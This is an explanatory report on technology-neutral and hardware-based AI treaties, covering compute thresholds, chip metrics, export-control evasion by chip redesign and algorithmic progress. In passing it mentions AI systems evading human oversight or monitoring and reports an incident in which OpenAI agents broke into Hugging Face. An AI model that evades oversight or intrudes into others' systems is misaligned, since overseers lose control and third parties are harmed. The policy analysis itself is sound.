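# Technology-neutral AI treaties: regulating what AI does or specifying the chips it runs on

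## What does it mean for an AI treaty to sit above the hardware?

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence can restrict the hardware layer, which consists of the chips, memory, networking and data centres that train and run AI systems. Or it can restrict what lies above that layer, such as a system's capabilities, its behaviour or how people use it, whatever hardware it runs on. Lawyers call a rule technology-neutral when it covers functions, effects or conduct without naming the technology that produces them.

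No treaty among the major powers limits frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), so the choice is still open. Miotti (2023) proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* that states ban the development of any AI system that uses more than an agreed amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a similar ban, led by the United States and China, with a scheme for tracking chips. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, used a different kind of measure. It argued that developers should base shared safety standards on a property of the models themselves, how well they predict text.

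### Chips, training and FLOP

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them. Training sets their values. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a stretch of text, and a computer compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. This is repeated over an enormous body of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and harmless assistants. After training, the weights are stored as a file. Running the model on new questions, which engineers call inference,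 uses similar arithmetic but doesn't change the weights.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and AI chips are built to do many of these operations at once. Each multiplication or addition of two numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, called training compute, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company NVIDIA, performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. At that speed, a single H100 would take about 32 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand of them would take about twelve days, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting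 for data.

For scale, Scher and colleagues estimate that training took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and roughly 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites that report's estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025.

Running a model's weights on chips also involves choosing how many bits to use for each number and which low-level software divides the work among thousands of chips. These choices and the chips make up the substrate, which is everything beneath a model's abstract description that carries out its computation. A rule can therefore depend on the substrate without naming a chip.

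### The working parts of a treaty

Four parts of a treaty matter here. Definitions establish what its terms cover. Obligations are what the parties must or must not do. Verification is how each party checks whether the others comply. Amendment rules set out who may change the text and how quickly. Drafters often put lists, units and numbers in a technical annex, which the parties can revise through a faster procedure than the main text allows.

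The nearest thing to an existing AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe says the text is "essentially technology-neutral" so that it can stand the test of time. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in the legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, covers any "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and does not mention chips. The obligations concern uses and their effects. For instance, states must assess risks to human rights and democracy and give people a way to challenge decisions that an AI system made about them. Verification is light, since a Conference of the Parties, where governments are represented, reviews how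 far states have carried out their duties.

However, the convention does not limit frontier AI. It does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It is also not yet in force. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026.

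The model text from *If Anyone Builds It* is a more useful guide to amendment than the convention. It would let the head of a new agency change a compute limit immediately, for thirty days, pending approval by a council of states.

### Three senses of "neutral"

Reed (2007) observed in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that people who recommend neutrality use the term in "a number of divergent senses". Three of them are relevant to an AI treaty.

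One meaning of technology neutrality is that the law should not favour one technology over another. The European Union's 2002 telecommunications rules, which *On technology neutral policies for e-identity* quotes, asked national regulators neither to impose a particular type of technology nor to discriminate in its favour. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) took this to mean that the market, not the state, should decide which technologies succeed. Europe had earlier done the opposite by imposing the GSM standard on mobile telephony. An AI treaty that is neutral in this sense would treat equivalent chips alike, whichever country made them.

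Technology neutrality can also mean that the law should regulate effects and leave the means open. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, tie this meaning to an older distinction in safety and pollution law between performance and design standards. A performance standard sets the required result, such as how much radio interference a device may cause, while a design standard prescribes the component or technique. Emissions trading, the example in Ojanen (2025), *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation*, follows the performance model because it rewards a firm for cutting carbon emissions without prescribing how.

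Neutrality can also be a drafting technique, the use of general wording that drafters hope will last. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, Koops (2006) argues that legislation should abstract from concrete technologies far enough to be sustainable, yet still give people enough legal certainty to know what it requires of them today. Whether general wording does last longer is disputed. Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argues from copyright law that it often defeats its own purpose.

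These aims can conflict. The clearest case is the EU's AI Act, where a departure from neutrality in the effects sense helped the law to last. The European Commission's 2021 proposal was neutral in that sense because it sorted AI systems by use and by the risk of that use. After the arrival of ChatGPT, which has no single use, legislators added duties for general-purpose models themselves, with stricter ones for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. France, Germany and Italy initially objected that the Act was supposed to regulate the application of AI "and not the technology as such". Ojanen concedes that the critics had a point about neutrality but finds that the Act would have been severely outdated without the addition.

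Ojanen also notes that the motives for technology neutrality can conflict. Someone who wants a law to last wants it to cover inventions that nobody has made yet, while someone who values neutrality because it leaves room for innovation would rather it didn't. Two governments could sign a "technology-neutral" AI treaty with these opposite hopes.

### One danger, six clauses

Suppose governments fear an AI system so capable that people can no longer control it. Their drafters could write any of the following provisions, in which the numbers are placeholders.

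1. **A named chip.** No Party shall permit any data centre to operate more than 1,000 NVIDIA H100 chips.
2. **A chip performance figure.** No Party shall permit any data centre to operate more than 1,000 chips with a Total Processing Performance of 15,000 or more.
3. **Total training operations.** No Party shall permit anyone to train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. **A capability score.** No Party shall permit anyone to develop an AI model that scores above an agreed level on an agreed set of tests.
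5. **A behaviour.** No Party shall permit anyone to deploy an AI system that evades human oversight.
6. **An effect or use.** No Party shall use an AI system, or permit its use, in a way that takes critical infrastructure out of human control.

The clauses become more neutral down the list, but hardware rules and neutral ones can't be sharply separated. In radio licensing, for example, EU law has required most spectrum licences to be technology-neutral since 2009. Yet Maxwell and Bourreau point out that engineers divide up the spectrum with certain technologies in mind, and that the width of the gaps between bands largely determines which technology an operator can deploy. Something similar happens at each level of the list.

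Clause 1 does not cover a rival company's equivalent chip or NVIDIA's next model. Clause 2 covers both because it uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which can be calculated for any maker's chip. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies, so an H100 has a TPP of 990 × 16, or 15,840. But Clause 2 is still based on the assumption that the danger requires individually fast chips, so ten thousand chips just below the threshold would not be covered.

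Clause 3 is neutral between digital machines, since it names no chip, maker or speed and 10²⁶ operations are the same count on all of them. But it assumes that danger comes from counted arithmetic, and that assumption weakens with algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of them had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report from a Chinese technology news site. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, clause 3 is not neutral between developers, because it may stop only the less efficient of two with equally capable models. Inspectors would also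 be unsure what to count on a computer that worked with continuous voltages instead of digital numbers.

Clause 4 replaces the arithmetic with a test, but the test relies on assumptions of its own. OpenAI proposed measuring pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that this figure does not depend on reinforcement learning. A treaty that limited how low the loss could go would be neutral about chips but quite specific about method, since it would work only while most of a model's ability came from pretraining. A cap on the finished model's test scores would assume less about how the model was trained, but more about the tests.

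Clause 5 is closer to what people fear. Kaplan has called for direct tests of how well models can evade monitoring, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. But the word "system" is ambiguous. It might mean the weights alone or a deployment configuration, which is the model together with the chip, number format, software and settings that run it. If the same weights behaved well on one chip and badly on another, whether "the model" complied would depend on the chip, and the treaty would have to address hardware, which its drafters had meant to avoid.

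Clause 6 is the most neutral and would cover kinds of machines that nobody has built yet. But it takes effect only once somebody is already using the system. The AI Act's original list of uses had a related problem, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model.

### What the parties promise and what inspectors check

A treaty can ban an AI system regardless of the hardware it runs on and still rely on specific hardware for verification. The first article of the model text from If Anyone Builds It forbids the development of superintelligence "by any means", while later articles have inspectors locate and monitor chips. Building superintelligence on hardware outside the inspectors' definition would still breach the treaty, but the chip inspections would not find it.

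Conversely, governments could check clause 1, which names a chip, partly through whistleblowers and intelligence reports. Scher and colleagues include both among their methods, and neither depends on a particular make of hardware. The Council of Europe's convention is neutral in both its rules and how compliance is checked, though its reviewers have a much easier task than catching a secret training run.

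Neutral promises so often end up with specific checks because they can be hard to enforce without them. Maxwell and Bourreau warn that performance standards can cost a regulator more to verify and enforce than design standards. They add that performance standards may be the wrong choice where compliance is hard to verify and the risk is high, as with the safety of nuclear power plants. Ojanen argues more broadly that neutrality works mainly at the abstract level of lawmaking and that implementation tends by necessity to be more specific. So before anyone can answer the complaint that a treaty "depends on chips", they need to know whether it is about what the treaty forbids or only about how the parties would detect violations.

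### The case for each side

Supporters of hardware limits argue that inspectors can check them. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, which is why Scher and colleagues consider their limits verifiable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a rule set at that level can leave ordinary computer owners alone. Governments can also agree more easily about chips than about behaviour. Two that distrust each other can count the same racks and reach the same number, whereas a dispute over whether a model "evaded oversight" could go on for months. If the wording is specific, everyone knows in advance what is forbidden. A hardware limit also applies before the dangerous system exists, when nobody yet has to know how it would behave.

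Those who would rather stay above the hardware reply that the chips themselves are not the danger. A design standard builds in the regulator's choice of technology, which can soon be out of date. Maxwell and Bourreau conclude that neutrality matters more when a technology's future is less certain, and AI's future is especially uncertain. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed hardware limit permits more capable systems every year. A party could also evade the limit by using chips that the definition does not cover. A rule about capability, behaviour or effect would apply whichever chips were used. It would also state what the parties want to prevent, so they could appeal to that purpose in cases that the drafters of a hardware list did not foresee.

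## How does a treaty that names chips define them?

The most detailed draft of a hardware treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It exists in three versions: the 2025 text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the November 2025 paper by Scher and colleagues, and a shorter account, MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026. The draft measures all other chips against one commercial chip, NVIDIA's H100. It uses several definitions to get from the word "AI" to a number of H100s.

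### From AI to AI chips

The treaty defines AI without reference to hardware, as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action in the physical, social or digital world. Scher and colleagues adapted this definition from a US Senate bill on AI whistleblowers and concede that it may be too broad, since it should not apply to a spellchecker. They chose a broad definition because a treaty that prohibited only machine learning might encourage researchers to develop another method that falls outside it.

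The treaty defines artificial superintelligence by its effect, as AI so far beyond human cognitive ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could test for that safely, so the parties presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and over the treaty's limits is aiming for superintelligence. A government that caught such a developer would not have to prove what the developer meant to build.

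The hardware definitions start with "advanced computer chips", meaning chips made with a 28-nanometre or finer process. The figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers generally mean more transistors in the same area. Because 28 nanometres is an old generation, the category includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The definition has little effect because parties may trade these chips freely among themselves and need authorisation only to sell them outside the treaty.

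"AI chips" are a subset of these and matter far more. The draft describes them as "specialized integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computations" and lists graphics processing units (GPUs), tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's own AI chips) and neural processing units (NPUs), which many new laptops contain. Under the draft, the term may also include hardware intended for other work that people can effectively repurpose. These two tests can give different answers for the same chip, because the first depends on the designer's intent and the second on what the chip can do. A note in brackets leaves the precise definition to an annex.

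Scher and colleagues admit that "there isn't a bright line" between AI chips and other chips. They instead add up the computing capacity of a whole cluster. If its chips could be configured to train or run AI, and their total capacity is over the limit, the cluster needs monitoring whatever the maker calls the chips.

### The H100 as a unit of account

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. As in the earlier list of clauses, an H100's Total Processing Performance (TPP) is 990 × 16, or 15,840. The formula in the treaty text looks a little different:

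TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. That makes one multiplication and one addition, hence the 2. An H100 performs 495 trillion of these per second, and 2 × 495 × 16 is again 15,840. The text also specifies the "non-sparse" speed, because some chips can skip zeros in the data and their makers advertise the higher speed that results. (The November paper uses 989 trillion operations instead of 990, which lowers the TPP to 15,824.)

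The formula includes bit length because chips can run faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The same H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,980 × 8 is also 15,840. If a chip performs *s* operations per second on *b*-bit numbers and 2*s* on numbers half as long, its TPP is the same for both, because 2*s* × *b*/2 = *s* × *b*. Without the bit length, an inspector could count an H100 as one chip or two, depending on which speed they took from the data sheet.

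The correction works only if speed rises in exact proportion as bit length falls. A designer could build a chip that handles 4-bit numbers six times as fast as 16-bit ones, instead of four times, and it would have two different TPPs, one for each bit length. The draft has no rule for choosing between them. American trade rules that use the same formula use the higher figure.

The draft treaty uses the H100 as a unit for measuring any maker's chips, so a chip with a TPP of 7,920 counts as half an H100-equivalent. Its examples of clusters over the limit include Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and a group of 32 Google TPUs, as well as NVIDIA systems. Nuclear arms control similarly measures nuclear explosions in kilotons, each equal to the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps, limited underground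 nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

So the draft is closer to clause 2 in the earlier list, which sets a chip performance figure, than to clause 1, which names a chip. It also covers a case that clause 2 misses, since ten thousand slower chips in one place still add up to a large total.

Miotti's 2023 treaty defined "advanced hardware" more neutrally, as powerful chips that can be used to build AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP. It named no chip and set no speed. An inspector would have trouble applying this definition because almost any modern chip could contribute to such a system, given enough copies or enough time.

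### Sixteen chips and three limits

A "covered chip cluster" is any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. Governments must place every such cluster in a declared facility and open it to monitoring. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if they are networked to work on a job together, or if the links between their housings carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than that, so ordinary broadband would not turn a neighbourhood's computers into a cluster. Three servers with eight H100s each form a covered cluster if they are in the same building, but two do not, because their total of sixteen H100s does not exceed the threshold.

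The draft also limits the total computation in a training run. The times below are for sixteen H100s running 16-bit arithmetic without a pause.

| Training compute | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of a model after its pretraining | 73 days |
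| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on all training | 2 years |

Sixteen H100s together perform 16 × 990 trillion, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. At that rate, 10²² operations take about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ take two years. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reaches the same times with more realistic assumptions, 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent use, because 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed and 50 percent use halves it. With 16-bit arithmetic at 50 percent use, the times would double to two weeks and four years.

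The cluster limit therefore backs up the training limit. Someone with sixteen undeclared H100s, few enough to avoid monitoring, would have to run them for about two years to break the 10²⁴ ban, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". They accept that people could pass 10²² unnoticed. Their notes don't include a time for 10²³, but by the same arithmetic it would take only about ten weeks. That is a weakness, because the 10²³ limit exists to stop large modifications to existing models, many of which anyone can download and governments can't recall.

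The draft counts FLOP as either the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If a 32-bit operation is equivalent to two 16-bit ones, it counts as two, while an 8-bit operation counts as one, so a developer can't get under the limit by switching formats. Miotti's definition was easier to avoid because it counted only 32-bit operations, and developers now do most training at lower precision. But the newer rule and TPP treat low-precision operations differently. Sixteen H100-equivalents of a chip that reached its rating on 4-bit numbers would perform four times as many operations per second as in the table. If training worked well at that precision, the chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months.

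Other drafters have picked very different numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them limit training compute, with bans starting at levels from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Only the MIRI draft states its hardware limit in H100s. Two others require licences for clusters above 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or about 100 and 1,000 H100s.

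The limit of sixteen is a compromise. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce, because inspectors would have difficulty finding small clusters. According to MIRI, a cluster of sixteen is about the size of one at a well-funded university lab, and an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. The drafters expect that the limit might still have to fall to eight, the number the book treated as clearly safe.

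### Why measure hardware at all?

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the finished system can do. They chose to limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under a capability limit, the first firm evidence of a breach may be the dangerous model itself. A breach of a hardware limit, such as seventeen H100s assembled in an undeclared room, can be discovered earlier, while other governments still have time to respond.

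Chips are also easier to trace than software. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a small number of plants could record new chips before anyone could hide them. Scher and colleagues caution that China has an emerging supply chain of its own.

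Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group without inspection powers, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, they would fill more than 60,000 clusters of sixteen. The ability to count chips is therefore a much stronger argument for limits on large data centres than for a limit as low as this one.

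A numerical definition also lets a company know before it buys anything whether a cluster would need monitoring. The company only has to look up the chip's speed and do one multiplication. Scher and colleagues point out that arms control treaties often use numerical caps to avoid arguments over wording. They also expect little disruption to other industries. Some plants make both AI chips and smartphone chips, but inspectors can currently tell the two kinds of chip apart by the AI chips' large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication.

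All of these arguments depend on frontier AI continuing to need large numbers of specialised chips. The drafters concede that if a new approach needed far fewer, governments would probably have to update the agreement and might find it much harder to enforce. That is one reason the draft also restricts some research.

### Three borderline cases

Gaming cards are designed for graphics, but people can also train AI on them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 100 high-end cards have the computing power of 33 H100s. One card at home is far below the draft treaty's limit, but 49 in the same place exceed it, even if they aren't connected. Read literally, the draft would require a government to declare a gaming café with 50 top-of-the-range PCs and open it to inspectors.

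Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider three options for consumer graphics cards: exempt them, register them or ban their sale. They favour an exemption because intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably soon notice a state or large company using such cards on a big scale, and because recalling the ones already sold would be impractical. Small malicious groups could still use the exempted cards.

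An exemption would spare the café, but it would require the line between consumer chips and AI chips that the MIRI drafters tried to avoid. Aarne and Petrie note that NVIDIA's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre products. A manufacturer could sell much the same chip under a consumer label unless the annex defined "consumer" by more than how a chip is marketed.

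Suppose a laptop has a built-in AI accelerator, or NPU, that performs 40 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 320, about a fiftieth of an H100's, so 792 of these laptops would equal sixteen H100s, and an office building with 800 of them would be over the limit. It is unclear whether the laptops count at all. The draft lists NPUs by name, but an NPU is usually one part of a processor that also runs the spreadsheet and the web browser, so the chip as a whole is not "designed primarily" for AI.

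The November paper makes this case worse by adding a second way for a cluster to exceed the limit, which is to have more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in sixteen H100s. A laptop's NPU often shares the machine's main memory. If inspectors counted that memory at 16 gigabytes per laptop, 81 laptops would exceed the limit.

The drafters plainly did not intend this, since they wanted to leave ordinary users alone. The annex could fix the problem by exempting any chip below, say, a tenth of an H100-equivalent. But a developer could then assemble thousands of chips just under that threshold, so the annex would also have to specify when a collection of small chips counts.

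TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate, but memory speed is sometimes what limits the chip. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. If it is serving only a few users, it does little arithmetic with each weight it reads, so its arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. Of two chips with the same TPP, the one with faster memory could then produce answers much more quickly, but they would count as equal under the draft.

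Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters but judge operations per second more important overall. That judgment is easier to defend for training than for running a finished model, because training reuses each weight across many examples at once. Their draft mainly limits training, so the choice suits its purpose. A treaty about the use of AI would have more reason to measure memory speed.

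The memory test is meant to prevent illicit training spread across several small clusters, and it also restricts some chips with low total processing performance (TPP). For a chip with a quarter of an H100's TPP and 160 gigabytes of memory, the arithmetic test would allow 64 in one place, while the memory test would allow only eight. But the test measures only memory capacity, not how fast the chip can read it, so it would not lower the number allowed for a chip with a small, very fast memory.

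Regulators have had trouble with a single measure of performance before. The United States replaced an older measure in 2006 because it equated cheap off-the-shelf computers with special-order high-performance machines, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) combined a TPP limit with one on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. A treaty could do the same, but its annex would then need a third hardware number in addition to those for arithmetic and memory size, and governments would have to agree on all three.

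## How quickly do hardware limits go out of date?

A hardware limit can stop working while its wording stays the same. Manufacturers can redesign chips to fall just below it, and researchers can find methods that reach the same capability with less compute. Developers can move work to places that the limit doesn't count, such as many small sites. Engineers may also build machines that the limit's unit of measurement doesn't fit. These changes happen at very different speeds. A chip redesign has taken as little as a month, whereas nobody knows whether some of the more exotic machines will ever train a frontier model.

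### Chips designed to fit the rule

American export controls are the best natural experiment so far. Since October 2022 the United States has used performance limits to restrict the sale of AI chips to China, and NVIDIA has had a strong commercial reason to design chips that stay within those limits.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) came out on 7 October 2022, and the chip limits took effect two weeks later. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a TPP, as the measure is now called, of at least 4,800. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), by the law firm Arent Fox, gives the same data-rate threshold. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second and a TPP of 4,992. The Bureau would review licence applications for most sales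 to China with a presumption of denial.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of the two thresholds. In November 2022 NVIDIA announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second and the same computing speed. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. Its TPP was more than three times the limit, but its slower links kept it legal. DeepSeek later reported that it had trained V3, the model underlying DeepSeek-R1, on 2,048 H800s.

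The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the limits a year after the first rule, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which appeared on 25 October and took effect on 17 November. The new rule dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. It also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a designer could have divided one powerful chip into several small ones, each below 4,800, and sold them together. A lower tier, with lighter licensing terms, started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

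NVIDIA then designed the H20. Its TPP was 2,368 and its density about 2.9, just outside both parts of the lower tier. It had about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance. However, its memory speed, which the 2023 rule did not cover, was 4 terabytes per second. That was faster than the H100's, which helps when running trained models.

NVIDIA also adapted a gaming card to stay under the limit. The rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP reached 4,800. NVIDIA's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,300, so the company produced a version for China with about 4,700.

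In April 2025 the American government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. Officials relented that summer. The Bureau's 2026 rule went further, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, a successor to the H100, falls below both limits. The rule raised the TPP ceiling for chips that China might be able to buy to more than four times the 2022 limit of 4,800. The ceiling rose because the government changed its mind about what it wanted to sell, not because technology forced it to, and the limits in a treaty annex could change for the same reason.

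The A800 and H800 would not have got around MIRI's draft treaty, which adds up the TPP of a whole cluster regardless of link speed. An H800 would count as one H100. The draft would be less effective against the H20. By TPP alone, 107 H20s would fit under its limit of sixteen H100-equivalents, and together they would have about eight times the memory bandwidth of sixteen H100s. The separate limit on memory size in the drafters' November paper would reduce the number to thirteen. Adding up capacity therefore removes the reward for making chips just below a threshold, but chipmakers could still gain by improving whatever the total leaves out.

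The speed of revision may transfer less well to a treaty than the rest of the American experience, because one government wrote the rules and could change them alone. It also gave little warning. When companies asked for more time to adapt, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied that delaying the 2022 rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. Rival governments that spent six months negotiating a lower limit would give each other the same opportunity. The thirty-day emergency power in the MIRI draft would help if the council then approved the change.

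Frequent revision also burdens those who have to comply. The Bureau received 43 relevant responses to the 2022 chip rule, including a complaint that only a small group of specialists could understand it. The Bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation.

### The same capability for less compute

Algorithmic progress weakens a hardware limit even if every chip stays the same. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this progress happens. Models soon score close to full marks on any single test, so the researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. From these they estimated a capability number for each model and a difficulty number for each test. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 percent.

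They then related capability to training compute:

C = k × log F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, and the logarithm is natural. k is how much capability a developer gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The researchers found k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. By this estimate, a capability that requires 10²⁵ FLOP today will require about a sixth of that next year, and 10²⁴ FLOP after about 15 months.

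The sixfold figure is uncertain, mostly because of k. To estimate k, the researchers needed families of models that differed in size but not in training recipe, and they had enough data on only three, all from Meta's LLaMA series. They were suspicious of the result from the newest family, LLaMA 3.1, but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their overall range is from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year. A separate estimate, based on the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable models, was about ninefold.

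| Basis of the estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP to become 10²⁴ | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 family | 4 times | 20 months | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA family | 5 times | 17 months | 8 × 10²² |
| Average of the three families | 6 times | 15 months | 4.6 × 10²² |
| Most efficient methods | 9 times | 13 months | 1.4 × 10²² |
| LLaMA 3.1 family | 20 times | 9 months | 1.3 × 10²¹ |

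Even the slowest of these rates is fast by the standards of treaties. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to train. At the sixfold rate, a developer could have matched it within the limit by that autumn. At that rate, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 would come within the limit in about two and a half years. After a little over five years it would need only 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s could perform in a week.

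If governments instead tried to hold capability constant by lowering the hardware limit, they would have to cut it from 16 H100s to fewer than three after one year and to less than half of one after two. That last limit is roughly the power of one or two high-end gaming cards, and no inspectorate could find all such cards.

A fixed compute limit would still slow AI progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability was rising by 0.55 units a year, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and that better methods alone would contribute about 0.3 of that. If training compute were frozen, a 0.55-unit gain would take nearly two years instead of one.

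The sixfold rate also may not apply equally to small and large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little at small scale and much more at large scale. In his example, which uses invented numbers, one design saves a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵. If many real improvements are like this, a very low limit would go out of date more slowly than the table suggests, because the methods that made large runs more efficient would do less for small ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their formula assumes the same rate at every scale and that they lacked the data to test that assumption.

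### Anthropic's disclosure

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so outsiders had to estimate how closely capability still tracked compute. Anthropic provided unusually useful evidence in December 2026, when it disclosed that most Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Many had used far less, according to IT之家. McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone can miss capable models, and that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms. He also said that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, IT之家 reported. In that July 2026 incident, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

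Anthropic once supported 10²⁶ as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. The recommendation is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's own interests.

The disclosure does not show that every frontier model can be trained with little compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that the disclosure refers only to "most" models, so the strongest ones could have used more, and that the consequences depend on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods found since then could cut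 this to about 10²⁶. On those numbers, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would still block a model of that quality, but only for about 15 more months if the compute needed falls sixfold each year.

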